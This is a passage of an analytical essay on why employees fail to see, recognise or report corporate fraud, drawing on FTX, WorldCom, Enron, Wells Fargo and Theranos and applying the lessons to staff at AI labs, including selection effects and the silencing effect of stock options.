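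Adam Yedidia was about as close to the fraud as anybody outside the four. He was Bankman-Fried's housemate at university and again in the Bahamas, and he helped build the system that processed customers' deposits and withdrawals. He learned that the deposits were going to an account that Alameda controlled. A bug in the system overstated Alameda's debt to customers by $500 million. After FTX fixed it in June 2022, the system showed a debt of $8 billion, according to Unchained.

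This worried Yedidia, and he asked Bankman-Fried about it during a game of padel. Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s college housemate and FTX employee details fateful conversation*, reports Yedidia's testimony that Bankman-Fried said the companies had been "bulletproof" the year before but no longer were, and that fixing this might take six months to three years. Yedidia stayed, and was still sending Bankman-Fried messages of support as FTX collapsed in November. He resigned only when he learned that Alameda had used the deposits to repay its lenders.

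In June, Yedidia knew that Alameda owed customers $8 billion, but he didn't know that it had spent the money. The debt alone didn't show that Alameda had stolen the money, because it might still have had it. Yedidia also had reasons not to find out, since Bankman-Fried was an old friend and had given him more than $10 million in bonuses.

Employees of LedgerX, an American exchange that FTX had bought, found a different piece of evidence. On 5 May 2022 Jim Outen told his boss, Julie Schoening, that Alameda got special treatment in several places in the code. McCarthy, in *Fired FTX worker who flagged Alameda back door*, summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of what followed. Schoening replied that the offshore exchange had less rigid rules, but that they should clean this up. She told LedgerX's chief executive, who raised it with Singh. Singh removed a section of code, and the chief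 executive thought this had solved the problem. Schoening lost her job in early August, and PYMNTS's *FTX Workers Knew of Alameda ‘Backdoor’ Long Before Collapse* reports conflicting accounts of why.

A spokesperson for LedgerX's later owner said an internal investigation had found no evidence that any LedgerX employee knew of code that let Alameda take customers' assets. The messages are compatible with this. Outen had noticed that Alameda got special treatment, but exchanges often give credit to market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time). Wang testified that such credit normally runs to millions of dollars, not billions. Someone who knew about the special treatment, but not its size or what Alameda did with it, could reasonably have thought it sloppy rather than criminal.

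At the trial, Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that the code was no secret, since any senior developer at FTX could see it. That may well be true, but a developer who read the code would learn only that Alameda was allowed to go into debt. The developer would also have needed FTX's internal balances and Alameda's accounts to learn that Alameda had gone $8 billion into debt and spent the money.

Two of FTX's senior lawyers were in a similar position. Ryne Miller, the top lawyer at the American affiliate, FTX.US, learned during the summer of 2022 that the software wouldn't force Alameda to sell its holdings, and Can Sun, his counterpart at the main exchange, learned it in August or September. Sun testified that he didn't understand that this let Alameda withdraw customers' money until Singh told him on 7 November. Cleary reports no evidence that Miller knew customers' money was being spent. Investigators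 found that Sun had structured loans to executives in a way that avoided scrutiny, but he could do that without knowing about the much larger fraud his colleagues were committing.

A third lawyer, Daniel Friedberg, may have known much more. The bankrupt company sued him, alleging among other things that he helped set up the account that received customers' deposits and drafted a backdated agreement to explain it. The case was still pending when Cleary wrote. If the allegations are right, Friedberg knew at least several fragments of the fraud.

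### Where staff kept their savings, and who complained

The best evidence that most of FTX's staff knew nothing is that many of them kept their pay on the exchange, which Bankman-Fried and other senior people encouraged, according to former employees in CoinDesk's *FTX Employees Were Encouraged to Keep Life Savings in the Now-Bankrupt Exchange*. Zane Tackett, the head of institutional sales, sent another $700,000 to FTX shortly before it stopped withdrawals. He said in Blockworks' *FTX Staff Lost ‘Significant Portions’ of Net Worth on Exchange* that he knew of no trouble before Bankman-Fried's tweet that week.

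Insiders' denials after a scandal are weak evidence that they didn't know, because people who did know also deny it. Leaving their savings in the company beforehand is better evidence, because it is much harder to fake. Tackett, a senior executive who recruited large customers, seems to have known no more than those customers did about where their money went.

Cleary describes a lawsuit over about $157 million that four former employees and their affiliates withdrew in the run-up to the bankruptcy. But around $73 million of it left in November, from an account in the name of one of them. By then CoinDesk had published a leaked Alameda balance sheet, and ordinary customers were also rushing to withdraw their money. Large withdrawals in September would be better evidence of inside knowledge than large withdrawals during that rush.

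Some people also complained. FTX didn't track complaints, so Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for the bankrupt company, looked for them in severance agreements. According to Cleary, it identified settlements of more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers. Those he describes include an outside lawyer who had sued in 2019, so they weren't all staff.

An FTX.US employee who alleged market manipulation and insider trading received a $1.8 million settlement after less than two months in a job that paid $200,000 a year. Friedberg dismissed an Alameda lawyer who had raised concerns about the firm handling customer funds without the licence it needed. The lawyer received $2 million after less than three months' work. An FTX.US executive wrote to Bankman-Fried and others that the group had misled regulators and investors. Friedberg suggested that the executive apologise, and the executive later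 resigned with a settlement worth more than $16 million. Quinn Emanuel concluded that FTX's lawyers had settled the complaints without properly investigating them.

Some people at FTX did notice problems, but most of their complaints were about things like weak controls on money laundering or price manipulation, rather than the mixing up of customers' funds that destroyed the company. Only one of the people Cleary describes alleged that outright. FTX hadn't settled with this person before it went bankrupt, and its lawyers later concluded that the company had dismissed the person for inappropriate conduct.

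### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telephone company, committed fraud by making false entries in its own ledger. It paid other companies to carry calls over their networks, and these "line costs" should have reduced its profits immediately. In 2001 and early 2002 the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had $3.8 billion of them recorded as investments instead. This spread the cost over many years and made the company look much more profitable than it was. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) treats the line costs separately from the exaggeration of revenues, which was another part of the fraud.

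Sullivan relied on the controller, the accounting director and two accounting managers to make the entries, and all four later pleaded guilty. Converge Digest's *MCI Releases Findings from Internal Investigation* (2003) attributes the fraud to a confined group of executives and employees. Others knew parts of it. According to Light Reading's *Reports*, some accountants balked at what management wanted and even looked for new jobs, while others who were aware of the conduct ignored it. Knowledge of the fraud extended well beyond the people who planned it, but not far outside the finance department.

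The internal auditors who exposed WorldCom's fraud started with no inside knowledge of it. In spring 2002 the team, led by Cynthia Cooper, was reviewing the company's investment spending when a finance manager mentioned "prepaid capacity". He couldn't explain what it was and sent them to the controller. One of the auditors, Gene Morse, had obtained fuller access to the accounting system than the team normally had, and he traced the entries from the investment accounts back to the line costs they had come from. The auditors then asked the managers who had made the entries for supporting documents, but there were none.

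Cooper reported to Sullivan, who asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the board's audit committee instead, and WorldCom announced the false entries on 25 June 2002. A handful of people had noticed an odd phrase and found proof within weeks, because the company's accounting system recorded every entry and one of them could search it. Morse might have failed if he had tried the same thing at FTX, where Daniel reports that 56 of the group's companies produced no financial statements.

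### Enron

Many people at Enron could see the central facts, and the company had published some of them in a footnote to its accounts. Enron owned shares in risky businesses and made deals with entities called Raptors, which promised to cover losses on those shares. But the Raptors' ability to pay depended on the value of Enron's own shares, so when both fell, Enron had to bear the losses itself. Until then, it had reported profits as if someone else were bearing the risk.

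Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president and trained accountant, testified under oath to the U.S. Congress in February 2002 about how she discovered the company's accounting fraud. She had worked at Enron since 1993, much of that time in other parts of the business. In June 2001 she took a job under the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, listing assets that Enron might sell. Several business units sent her analyses that showed losses coming back to Enron from the Raptors, entities it had used to hedge its investments. The Raptors eventually owed Enron more than $700 million. On 14 August, less than two months after starting the job, she wrote an anonymous letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. She met him on 22 August, and Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

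Sherron Watkins had worked at Enron for eight years before she noticed the problem, and she noticed it only after taking a job in which she saw figures from different units together. But once she began asking questions, she found that colleagues already knew that Enron's shares were propping up the Raptors. She told the U.S. Congress that this was "very common knowledge" and that most people assumed some accounting rule allowed it. A few had expressed concerns, but most of those who knew didn't recognize it as a problem.

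Employees outside Enron's finance department generally didn't know what was common knowledge inside it. At the end of 2000, Enron shares made up 62% of the assets in the employees' retirement plan, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). PBS (2002) reported that nearly 20,000 employees lost an estimated $1 billion, and the U.S. Department of Labor (2001) said that many had lost 70% to 90% of their retirement assets.

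This is weaker evidence of ignorance than the savings at FTX, because Enron made its own contributions to the plan in shares, which younger staff couldn't freely sell. Still, many people would have owned less Enron stock if they had understood the Raptors. Anthropic's staff also hold an enormous amount of their employer's stock. To an outsider, this is some evidence that they believe in the company, but Enron's staff believed in their company while it was committing fraud.

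### Wells Fargo

Far more employees took part in the misconduct at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, than in the fraud at FTX. Wells Fargo's branch staff had to meet very demanding sales targets, and many met them by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties over about two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. It had dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice in roughly five years, and it later admitted to prosecutors that the misconduct went back to 2002.

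An employee who had opened a false account knew all about it without having to piece anything together, and colleagues at the next desk could often see it happen. A single form with a forged signature was proof. Some employees complained to the bank, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in December 2013, nearly three years before the penalties. A fraud that needs thousands of people can therefore last for years, but lack of access to evidence can't be the reason.

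However, those thousands of people knew about cheating in the branches, which is different from knowing about the leaders' own conduct. The bank's independent directors concluded in 2017 that the board had heard in 2015 of only 230 dismissals, and had learned of the 5,300 through the settlement. A branch employee couldn't have corrected the lower figure, because she wouldn't have known what anyone had told the board. So even in a scandal that involved much of the workforce, very few people could see whether senior managers were being honest with the directors.

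### What decides who can see misconduct

The number of participants matters a great deal, because people who carry out a fraud can hardly avoid knowing something about it. But a participant may know only their own part. The developers who maintained FTX's payment system helped the fraud work without understanding it, and so did Tackett when he brought in customers. The number of people who have to understand the whole fraud is more important. At FTX that was about four people, although the fraud used the labour of the entire company.

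Employees' ability to detect fraud also depends on whether they can see records from other departments. Watkins and Morse both succeeded because they could see figures from another part of the company. FTX is a mixed case, since senior developers could see its code, but its bank accounts, balances and loans were spread across several companies and poorly recorded. Poor records make fraud harder to prove and harder to discover by accident.

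Whether any employee can recognise a fraud also depends on how many separate facts the proof requires. Suppose a company has 300 employees, recognising the fraud requires knowing three facts, and 30 employees know each fact. If knowing one fact makes an employee no more or less likely to know the others, the expected number who know all three is 300 × 0.1³, or 0.3, and there is about a 74% chance that nobody does. But if one document proves the fraud and 30 employees can open it, any of them could discover the fraud by reading it.

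Real facts aren't spread at random like this. People close to the money tend to know several of them, as Yedidia did, so the true chance that somebody knows them all is higher. But those people are often the leaders' friends. The calculation also helps explain how many employees at a company could know some of the facts while almost nobody knew all of them.

### Who would see misconduct at an AI lab

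The same considerations give very different answers for different kinds of misconduct at a lab. The table uses invented cases like those given earlier.

| Misconduct | Who has to take part | What would prove it | Staff with good access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secretly training a large model that the lab has promised in a contract not to train | Many engineers, and the people who allocate computing power | The contract and the training records | Dozens or more |
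| Leaving failed tests out of a published safety report | Whoever edits the report, and perhaps some of the testers | The test results and the report | The testing team |
| Inventing revenue | The finance chief and a few accountants | Ledger entries and customer contracts | Part of the finance department |
| Dismissing an engineer for reporting a danger | A manager, and usually someone in personnel or legal | Evidence of the real motive | The engineer, and a few others |
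| Lying to the board about whether a safety review took place | The chief executive | What the chief executive said, and what really happened | Possibly nobody |

Engineers are a good check on the secret training run. A large model needs a lot of computing power for weeks or months, and many people notice when they can't get any for their own work. But some of them would need to know about the contract to recognize the misconduct. An engineer can help train a model for months without knowing that the company has promised someone not to train it, just as developers at FTX moved deposits without knowing what Alameda did with them.

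Ordinary staff probably have better access to the failed tests than to any other evidence of misconduct. Those who ran the tests know the results, and the report is public, so they can compare the two. This puts them in a much better position than Yedidia. Comparing is harder if a lab splits the testing among teams that see only their own results, or if executives choose what to include from a summary that the testers never see. A lab may have good reasons for such restrictions, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping dangerous information from spreading, but they reduce the number of people who could catch a dishonest report.

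If an AI lab invented revenue, this would look more like the fraud at WorldCom. Accountants would have to make the false entries, and internal auditors might trace them, but the thousands of other employees would have no evidence of the fraud.

A lie to the board is the hardest to catch, even though the truth may be no secret. Suppose the chief executive tells the directors on a call that the safety team has reviewed a new model. The safety team knows that it hasn't, and might say so to anyone who asked. Proving the lie requires both what the team knows and what the directors heard, but neither group has any reason to think the other has evidence. OpenAI's board said it dismissed Altman because he hadn't been consistently candid with it, and most of the staff who then demanded his return had never been in a board meeting.

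It would help if directors spoke to the safety team without the chief executive in the room, or if the team could read what the board had been told about its work. Either would let someone compare what the team knows with what the board was told, and would require only one awkward conversation. Braver employees wouldn't help if nobody could make that comparison.

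## Why staff may not see misconduct for what it is

Employees who have the evidence still have to judge that somebody has done wrong (the recognition condition). This can take surprisingly long. At Theranos, a blood-testing company, laboratory staff saw the product give wrong results nearly every day. One of the staff who later exposed the company still wondered, after resigning, whether she was the problem.

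### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, to build a machine that could run hundreds of tests on blood from a finger prick. *Despotic Leadership and Ideological Manipulation at Theranos* (Tourish and Willmott, 2023) reports that she raised more than $700 million and that the company employed over 800 people at its peak. But its machine, the Edison, never ran more than 12 types of test. A former employee testified that Theranos ran most tests on other manufacturers' equipment, according to FOX Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and she later received an 11-year prison sentence. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, received 13 years.

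In *A Fish Rots from the Head Down* (*Journal of Management*, 2026), Crivelli, Hess and colleagues studied how Theranos employees responded to the fraud, using court testimony, internal emails, private messages, interviews and press reports covering 15 years. They conclude that Holmes controlled much of what employees knew and shaped how they interpreted it. Employees alternated between condoning the fraud and condemning it.

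Keeping information from employees can look innocent. In April 2012 Holmes asked a colleague to write a trade secret policy for team leaders. She wanted extra confidentiality around unpatented methods, "even inside a given team", according to their email exchange, *trade secret policy* (Doyle, 2012). An honest company with valuable methods might ask for the same thing, so employees who couldn't find out how part of the machine worked could assume the company was protecting its trade secrets.

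Holmes also gave employees a reason to excuse what they did see. In 2014, after several people had resigned or lost their jobs, she told a staff meeting that she was building a religion and that anyone who didn't believe should leave. Employees who believed the machine would save lives could see a failed test as only a setback, and a colleague who kept bringing it up as lacking commitment.

The University of St.Gallen's *A fish rots from the head down* (2026), a summary of a study, explains that startup employees are especially prone to missing misconduct because they have few established routines to compare a strange practice with. They may at first treat irregularities as temporary compromises, and their colleagues encourage them to do so. Doubts become harder to suppress as technical failures, secrecy and misleading claims pile up. Rebuffs and intimidation may keep people quiet at first,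 but they also erode trust in the founder. Some employees eventually save evidence, resign or report what they know.

### How two employees changed their minds

Erika Cheung joined Theranos in October 2013, straight from university. In her talk *Theranos, whistleblowing and speaking truth to power*, she recalls expecting it to be the first and last company she would work for. She started in research and development, where people expect things to fail, as she says in STAT's *Theranos Whistleblower Erika Cheung Thinks Elizabeth Holmes Should Spend Years in Prison*. About a month later, patients' samples began to arrive from a Walgreens pharmacy in Palo Alto, and the same failures could now give a patient a false result.

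Before testing a patient's blood at Theranos, Cheung had to run a control, a sample whose concentration she already knew. One control for a marker of prostate cancer should have read 0.2, but the company's Edison device gave 8.9, then 5.1, then 0.5. Her colleagues often got failed controls to pass by deleting outliers. This sounded legitimate because laboratories do sometimes discard extreme readings, but Theranos had not defined an outlier or made anyone in particular responsible for deciding what counted as one.

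The leaders' reactions were also hard to interpret. When Cheung reported failed vitamin D controls in November, Balwani emailed that the performance was "beyond unacceptable" and Holmes asked how fast they could resolve the issue. Anyone who read only that exchange would think the leaders cared about accuracy. But Cheung testified that an employee then left out some data so that the control appeared to pass, and the laboratory ran the patient's sample on the Edison after all.

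Theranos's handling of the samples regulators sent to check its laboratory was harder to excuse. Staff ran them on both the Edison and a conventional machine and got very different results. The company gave the regulators the conventional machine's results, even though it was using the Edison on patients.

Cheung took her worries to Balwani, who asked what qualified her to raise them and whether she wanted to work there. She and a colleague, Tyler Shultz, then had dinner with his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the board. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), she testified that they told him the company's account didn't match what was happening inside it. He replied that very intelligent people had told him the device would revolutionise health care. Cheung resigned the next day, in April 2014.

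After she resigned, Cheung began to think she might be the crazy one. An executive and a director had both dismissed her concerns, and Holmes was on the cover of major magazines. She stopped thinking so in 2015, when John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, told her that other people had similar concerns. She then wrote to the federal regulator, whose inspections led Theranos to void all the results from its own machines. She had the same evidence about the Edison before Carreyrou's call, but she hadn't known that other people saw it the same way. A secretive company can keep its staff from learning that for a long time.

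Tyler Shultz had at least as much reason to want Theranos to succeed. He met Holmes through his grandfather in 2011. According to Skeet, Lee and Cabral in *The Theranos Whistleblower*, he was so taken with the company's mission as an intern that he changed his degree from engineering to biology. When he worked there full time, the statistics team returned data as validated when he knew it had failed validation. He also looked inside an Edison and concluded that a pipette would let him do everything it did, as he recalls in NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022).

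Shultz still took the problems to Holmes, as an employee would if he thought his boss might want to fix them. On 11 April 2014 he emailed her that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. Balwani replied by belittling his grasp of basic mathematics, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Shultz left after eight months as an employee.

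Smith (2025) reports in *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal* that Shultz remembers the exact moment he realised Theranos was a fraud, which came when his lab team tested themselves for syphilis. His efforts to raise the problems internally look more like the gradual process that Crivelli and colleagues describe. People may well remember such a realisation as more sudden than it was.

### Who else could have recognised it

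More senior people noticed problems too. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed test validation for the Edison, told Holmes that the machine still had issues. According to Courthouse News, Holmes replied that she had made promises to customers and didn't have much choice. Gangakhedkar resigned in September 2013. Cheung arrived the following month and had to work out for herself what Gangakhedkar already knew.

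Theranos's official figures could also reassure staff. At Elizabeth Holmes's trial, her lawyer showed Adam Rosendorff, the former laboratory director, a company presentation that recorded issues with only 11 of more than 600 tests in early 2014. According to the Mountain View Voice, Rosendorff said "something was not squaring up" because he remembered more frequent failures. An employee who had seen only the presentation would have had little reason to worry.

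Tyler Shultz described Theranos as two worlds, the carpeted offices where Holmes was a goddess and the tiled laboratories where nothing worked. Tourish and Willmott suspect that many employees held both views or kept switching between them, but accept that nobody can tell how many really believed. Security cameras were everywhere and Balwani checked the entry logs daily, which suggests that the leaders didn't rely on employees' belief alone.

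Even the laboratory staff at Theranos saw only part of the crime. The jury convicted Holmes of deceiving investors but acquitted her on the counts about patients. Investors had seen financial projections ten times higher than the company's internal forecasts, and staff running vitamin D tests would not have discovered this from their work. Holmes's lawyers tried to show that Cheung, a lab employee, knew only a small part of the company and that her superiors were trying to fix the errors. The argument was self-serving, but a junior employee at an honest company with a faulty machine might have seen much the same things in the first month or two.

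It can also be hard to tell where ordinary exaggeration ends. Shultz, who now runs a startup, told NPR that investors sometimes tell founders to double, quadruple or "10x" a realistic revenue projection. *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (Weiss and Radoynovska, 2026) studied court records on founders prosecuted for fraud between 2000 and 2023, and found that these founders built, performed and protected a façade. An employee who helps prepare a flattering demonstration may struggle to tell whether it is part of a façade or just a sales pitch.

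Both studies cover only frauds that became public. At Theranos, the employees who came to condemn the company gave much of the testimony and many of the interviews, while those who never changed their minds probably left less of a record. The case is good evidence that staff can move from excusing a fraud to exposing it, but it doesn't show how many do. Carreyrou told NPR that he couldn't have broken the story without Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff, three people in a workforce of hundreds.

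### Responsible people at an irresponsible company

Somebody was lying at Theranos, but Kovarik (2025) argues in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that a company can also do terrible things when everyone in it is decent. He imagines an AI company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company cared only about money, it would risk destroying the world, because it would lose no more money that way than by going bankrupt.

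Kovarik suggests several ways a company could end up taking the gamble even if every employee would prefer to lose the market share. It could hire people who sincerely believe the risk is small. It could replace anyone who objects, so that objecting alone seems pointless. Or, if recognising the danger requires three facts, a separate team might work on each one and rarely talk to the others.

Nobody has to plan any of this, because companies that happen to work this way may do better than their competitors. Kovarik offers these mechanisms as possibilities and doesn't claim they are the main forces inside real AI companies. He also points out that replacing an objector takes time and the replacement is usually less skilled, so objecting achieves more than it may seem to.

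His example is about recklessness rather than misconduct, but hiring people by what they believe can also make misconduct harder to recognise.

### How selection can make a whole workforce wrong

Suppose 1,000 qualified people estimate the risk of a project. Their estimates vary, but the average is correct. Anyone who puts the risk above 8% refuses to work on it. The table shows who joins if the true risk is 10% and if it is 14%.

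| Estimate of the risk | People, if the true risk is 10% | People, if the true risk is 14% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 100 | 0 |
| 6% | 200 | 100 |
| 10% | 400 | 200 |
| 14% | 200 | 400 |
| 18% | 100 | 200 |
| 22% | 0 | 100 |
| Number who join | 300 | 100 |
| Average estimate of those who join | 4.7% | 6% |

If the true risk is 10%, the company gets 300 employees who all sincerely think the risk is acceptable, and their average estimate is less than half the true figure. A pool ten times as large would supply 3,000 employees with the same average, so hiring more people doesn't correct the mistake. If the true risk is 14%, the staff still all think it is acceptable, so an outsider who asked them whether the project was safe enough would get the same answer. The number of qualified people who refused to join would be more useful, but hardly anyone counts them.

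Some people join an AI lab because they think the risk is high and want to reduce it, and Anthropic seems to attract many of them. The belief that most affects who works there may be that its leaders can be trusted to handle the risk, because people who doubt this are less likely to apply and more likely to leave.

That affects how the remaining staff react to evidence. Suppose an employee finds a document that is four times as likely to exist at a company with dishonest leaders as at one with honest leaders. Somebody who was 50% sure that the leaders were honest should now be 20% sure, but somebody who was 95% sure should still be about 83% sure, and would probably not act on it. The second person would have to find three such documents, each independent of the others, and consider them together to fall below 50%. An employee who explains away each document and forgets it starts again from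 95% every time.

Employees' beliefs about risk also affect what they think is worth reporting. If a published safety report leaves out a failed test, an employee who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may assume an editor cut a minor detail. A more worried colleague may think the company hid its most important result.

### A reply from inside OpenAI

Commenting on Kovarik's post in 2025, an OpenAI employee who writes as leogao guessed that one of these mechanisms, selection, is very real. He said that many people who worry about human extinction from AI refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave. He thought the vast majority of his colleagues didn't see extinction from AI as a serious possibility, though AI has advanced so much since then that their views may have changed.

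He also confirmed that colleagues justify their work by saying somebody else would do it anyway. This replaces the question of whether the work is right with whether refusing would change anything, which is easier to answer comfortably.

He disagreed with Kovarik about dismissals. Apart from the complicated case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, he thought people don't really lose their jobs for caring about extinction risk. More often, he thought, they feel sidelined and choose to leave. Another commenter replied that a company that makes worried staff feel sidelined and puts off worried applicants has in effect filtered them out. Leaders are much more to blame under one explanation than the other, but under both the workforce ends up less worried.

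Leogao also doubted that restricting information to particular teams has mattered much so far. He said that OpenAI hadn't often done so, and that when it did, this made little difference to who was worried. He is probably right about extinction risk, because most of the arguments about it are public. But evidence of a lie to investors or directors is private and may be scattered, as it was at FTX.

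His most useful point may be that staff can ignore a troubling fact even when there is no taboo around it and leaders haven't hidden it, because most of them aren't interested. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and for most people a job is just a job. They care about their families, their pay and whether they like their colleagues, and don't try to settle deep disagreements with the person at the next desk.

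### Staff at each lab trust their own

Another commenter thought Kovarik had missed an important reason employees accept risky decisions. Staff often believe their company would use power better than whichever company would replace it. They think it would lobby for better laws, for example, or take cheap precautions that a rival would skip. On this view, even a risky decision can be good for the world if it keeps the company competitive.

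The reasoning may be correct for some labs, but the commenter was worried because people at so many different companies believe it. If the staff at each of four labs think their own lab is the safest, at least three of the four groups are wrong. The weaker belief, that one's own lab is better than its likely replacement, could be true at several labs at once, particularly if one competitor is much worse than the others. But outsiders can't find out which labs those are by asking the staff, who would say the same thing everywhere.

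This belief can also make deception easier to excuse. An employee who thinks the world will be safer with her company in the lead may feel that an overly reassuring statement to a regulator is justified. Staff at Theranos could similarly excuse deception by telling themselves that the finished machine would help patients.

Loyal staff may find it hard to test their belief in the leaders. Suppose Anthropic does something that seems at odds with its mission, such as accepting investment from Gulf states. Its leaders presumably give staff a fuller explanation than they give the public. Staff then know more than outsiders, but they learned it from the people whose honesty is in question. Persuasive leaders would have a good explanation whether or not they were honest. An explanation is stronger evidence of honesty if it implies something an employee can check, for instance that the investors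 have no say in the company's decisions.

Checking also takes time. A researcher who studies how models reason would have to set that work aside to find out what the company's lobbyists had said about a state bill. Most researchers will reasonably leave such things to leaders they trust.

### Where AI labs differ from Theranos

The most obvious difference is that AI labs have products that work. Their staff use the models every day, and many have the expertise to test them, so a lab that falsely claimed to have a coding model could hardly fool its own engineers for long. Customers and outside evaluators can test released models too.

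However, Cheung saw within a month or two that something was badly wrong at Theranos, even though she was a recent graduate, because she had control samples with known answers. AI staff have a similar check when they test what a model can do, since they can see whether a program runs. They have no equally good check for many claims about safety, because nobody can supply a model whose true level of danger is already known. Even with Anthropic's private figures, METR could conclude only that the company's models had plausibly crossed its warning threshold. If specialists can't settle whether a statement is too reassuring, an employee will find it hard to call it dishonest.

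A working product can also give leaders unearned credibility on other subjects. At Theranos, where the product didn't work, Cheung would read Holmes's interviews at her lab bench and wonder what Holmes was talking about. Staff at a successful AI lab have often seen their leaders' boldest predictions come true. They may then trust what the same leaders tell investors or the board, although a model's performance is not evidence that those statements are true.

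If leogao is right that AI labs don't keep teams apart, their staff can probably compare notes more easily than Theranos staff could. An employee with doubts might quickly find a colleague who shares them, without waiting for a journalist to call. But colleagues can also talk each other out of their doubts, as they did at Theranos, and those who joined because they trusted the leaders will mostly reassure the doubters. The University of St.Gallen also warns against mistaking a flat hierarchy for open communication, since a founder can control information and decisions even in a company with hardly any formal ranks.

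Clear standards, written in advance, would help staff more than encouragement to speak freely. Cheung's colleagues could delete almost any reading because Theranos had never defined an outlier. If a lab writes down what would count as a failure before it runs a test, staff can compare that with what leaders decide afterwards. The labs' safety frameworks do some of this, but leaders can rewrite them. An employee who sees the lab relax a threshold just after a model fails it would still have to decide whether the old threshold really was a mistake.

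## Why staff who know often stay silent

An employee who has seen misconduct and recognised it still has to tell somebody (the reporting condition). Most of the named whistleblowers in the study by Dyck and colleagues lost their jobs or responsibilities for reporting it. At an AI lab, an employee may also risk shares worth several times everything else she owns.

### Stock options and whistleblowing

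Suppose an employee has options to buy shares at $20 each and the shares trade at $25, so she can make $5 on each. If news of a fraud cuts the share price by 20%, about the average fall in the American study, the shares drop to $20 and her profit disappears. An employee with many options therefore has good reason to hope that nobody exposes a fraud before she has cashed in.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for signs that stock options keep staff quiet. They used 784 shareholder actions involving 663 companies, and compared the options that misreporting companies gave ordinary staff with those given by a control group.

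According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the misreporting companies granted ordinary staff options averaging 2.49% of all their shares between the start of the misreporting and its discovery, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. They also granted more than they did in years without violations, so they hadn't simply been generous employers all along.

The other comparison was among the misreporting companies. Those where an employee blew the whistle had granted options averaging 1.37% of their shares, while those where no employee did had granted 2.44%, or 78% more. Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a financial reason to keep quiet.

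In his published discussion of the paper, Richard Sloan, an accounting scholar at Berkeley, calls the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial", and puzzling in several respects. He thinks more research is needed to rule out other explanations and to understand what motivates the employees.

Other explanations are possible. Fast-growing companies tend to pay people in options and also face pressure to fake growth when real growth stops, so options would correlate with fraud even if they never silenced anyone. Differences between industries might also explain part of the gap in whistleblowing. Healthcare employees expose fraud unusually often because they can claim rewards, and if healthcare companies also grant fewer options, that alone would produce some of the gap.

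The options also look small for a bribe. The misreporting companies granted options on an extra 0.87% of their shares. At a company worth $2 billion with 5,000 employees, that is about $3,500 worth of shares per person, and most of those employees would have had nothing to reveal. Managers who wanted to buy silence would do better to reward the few who knew, and company-wide averages can't show whether they did. The link between larger grants and fewer whistleblowers is therefore better supported than the idea that managers make the grants for that purpose.

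*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) suggests that options may also encourage staff to join in. Companies that gave ordinary staff more options did more to flatter their results. They did this mainly through business decisions that ordinary staff are close to, such as selling on overly lenient credit or producing more goods than needed, rather than by changing accounting judgements. The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price, and weaker where the board was more independent. The researchers caution that options may still do more good than harm, because they also make people work harder.

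AI labs differ from these companies mainly in how much money employees have at stake. Early employees' options usually let them buy shares at such a low price that the options behave much like ordinary shares, so a 20% fall in the share price reduces their value by about 20% rather than making them worthless. But somebody with $10 million in shares would still lose $2 million, hundreds of times the value of the shares in the example above.

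### Shares that staff can't sell when they like

Employees' shares usually vest, or become theirs, gradually. An employee who leaves or is dismissed normally loses any shares that haven't vested.

A researcher at a listed company might have $3 million in vested shares and another $2 million due to vest over the next two years. If the company dismisses her, she loses the $2 million and her salary but keeps the $3 million, and she may well have sold most of those shares as they vested. Selling because she had learned of a fraud would be illegal, but if she already sells routinely, she has less to lose when she learns of one.

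An employee who knows of misconduct at a private lab may have had no chance to sell her shares. The company decides when to hold a tender offer, who can take part and how much each person can sell. She may have to wait years after leaving for the next sale, and until then she depends on the goodwill of the people she would be accusing. A scandal can also delay or cancel a sale for everybody, which OpenAI's staff had reason to fear in November 2023.

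A whistleblower may also cost her colleagues a lot of money. If her disclosure took 10% off Anthropic's listing price, its employees would lose about $23 billion in total. Few of them would be grateful, even if they agreed that the public ought to know.

Shared ownership can therefore keep a whole group quiet at once. In the earlier example, ten people know about a fraud and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If a coming share sale cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that anyone reports the fraud falls from 89% to 18%.

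### Whether rich employees are freer to speak

The opposite argument is that people who have already made a fortune are freer to anger their employer. An engineer with $10 million in the bank can pay a lawyer and live comfortably even if nobody hires her again.

Wealth makes it easier for employees to speak up only if the company can't take it away. Suppose two employees each hold $10 million in shares that would become worthless if they spoke up. One has another $10 million in the bank from earlier tender offers, so she would lose half of her wealth. The other has $200,000 in savings and would lose 98% of his. He is also a multimillionaire on paper, but he is in a much weaker position to speak.

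After several large tender offers, OpenAI and Anthropic probably both employ some people in the first position. Anthropic should have many more soon, as the limits on selling expire and the company loses control over when staff can sell. If money is a large part of what keeps people quiet, criticism from Anthropic's current and former staff should increase during 2027. An increase could have other causes, such as worse conduct by the leaders, but no change at all would be evidence against the idea that shares had been holding people back.

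Wealth may also change what employees want to say. Those who became rich because they decided to join a company have a reason to think well of its leaders. They may see nothing to criticise, even if they feel free to speak.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

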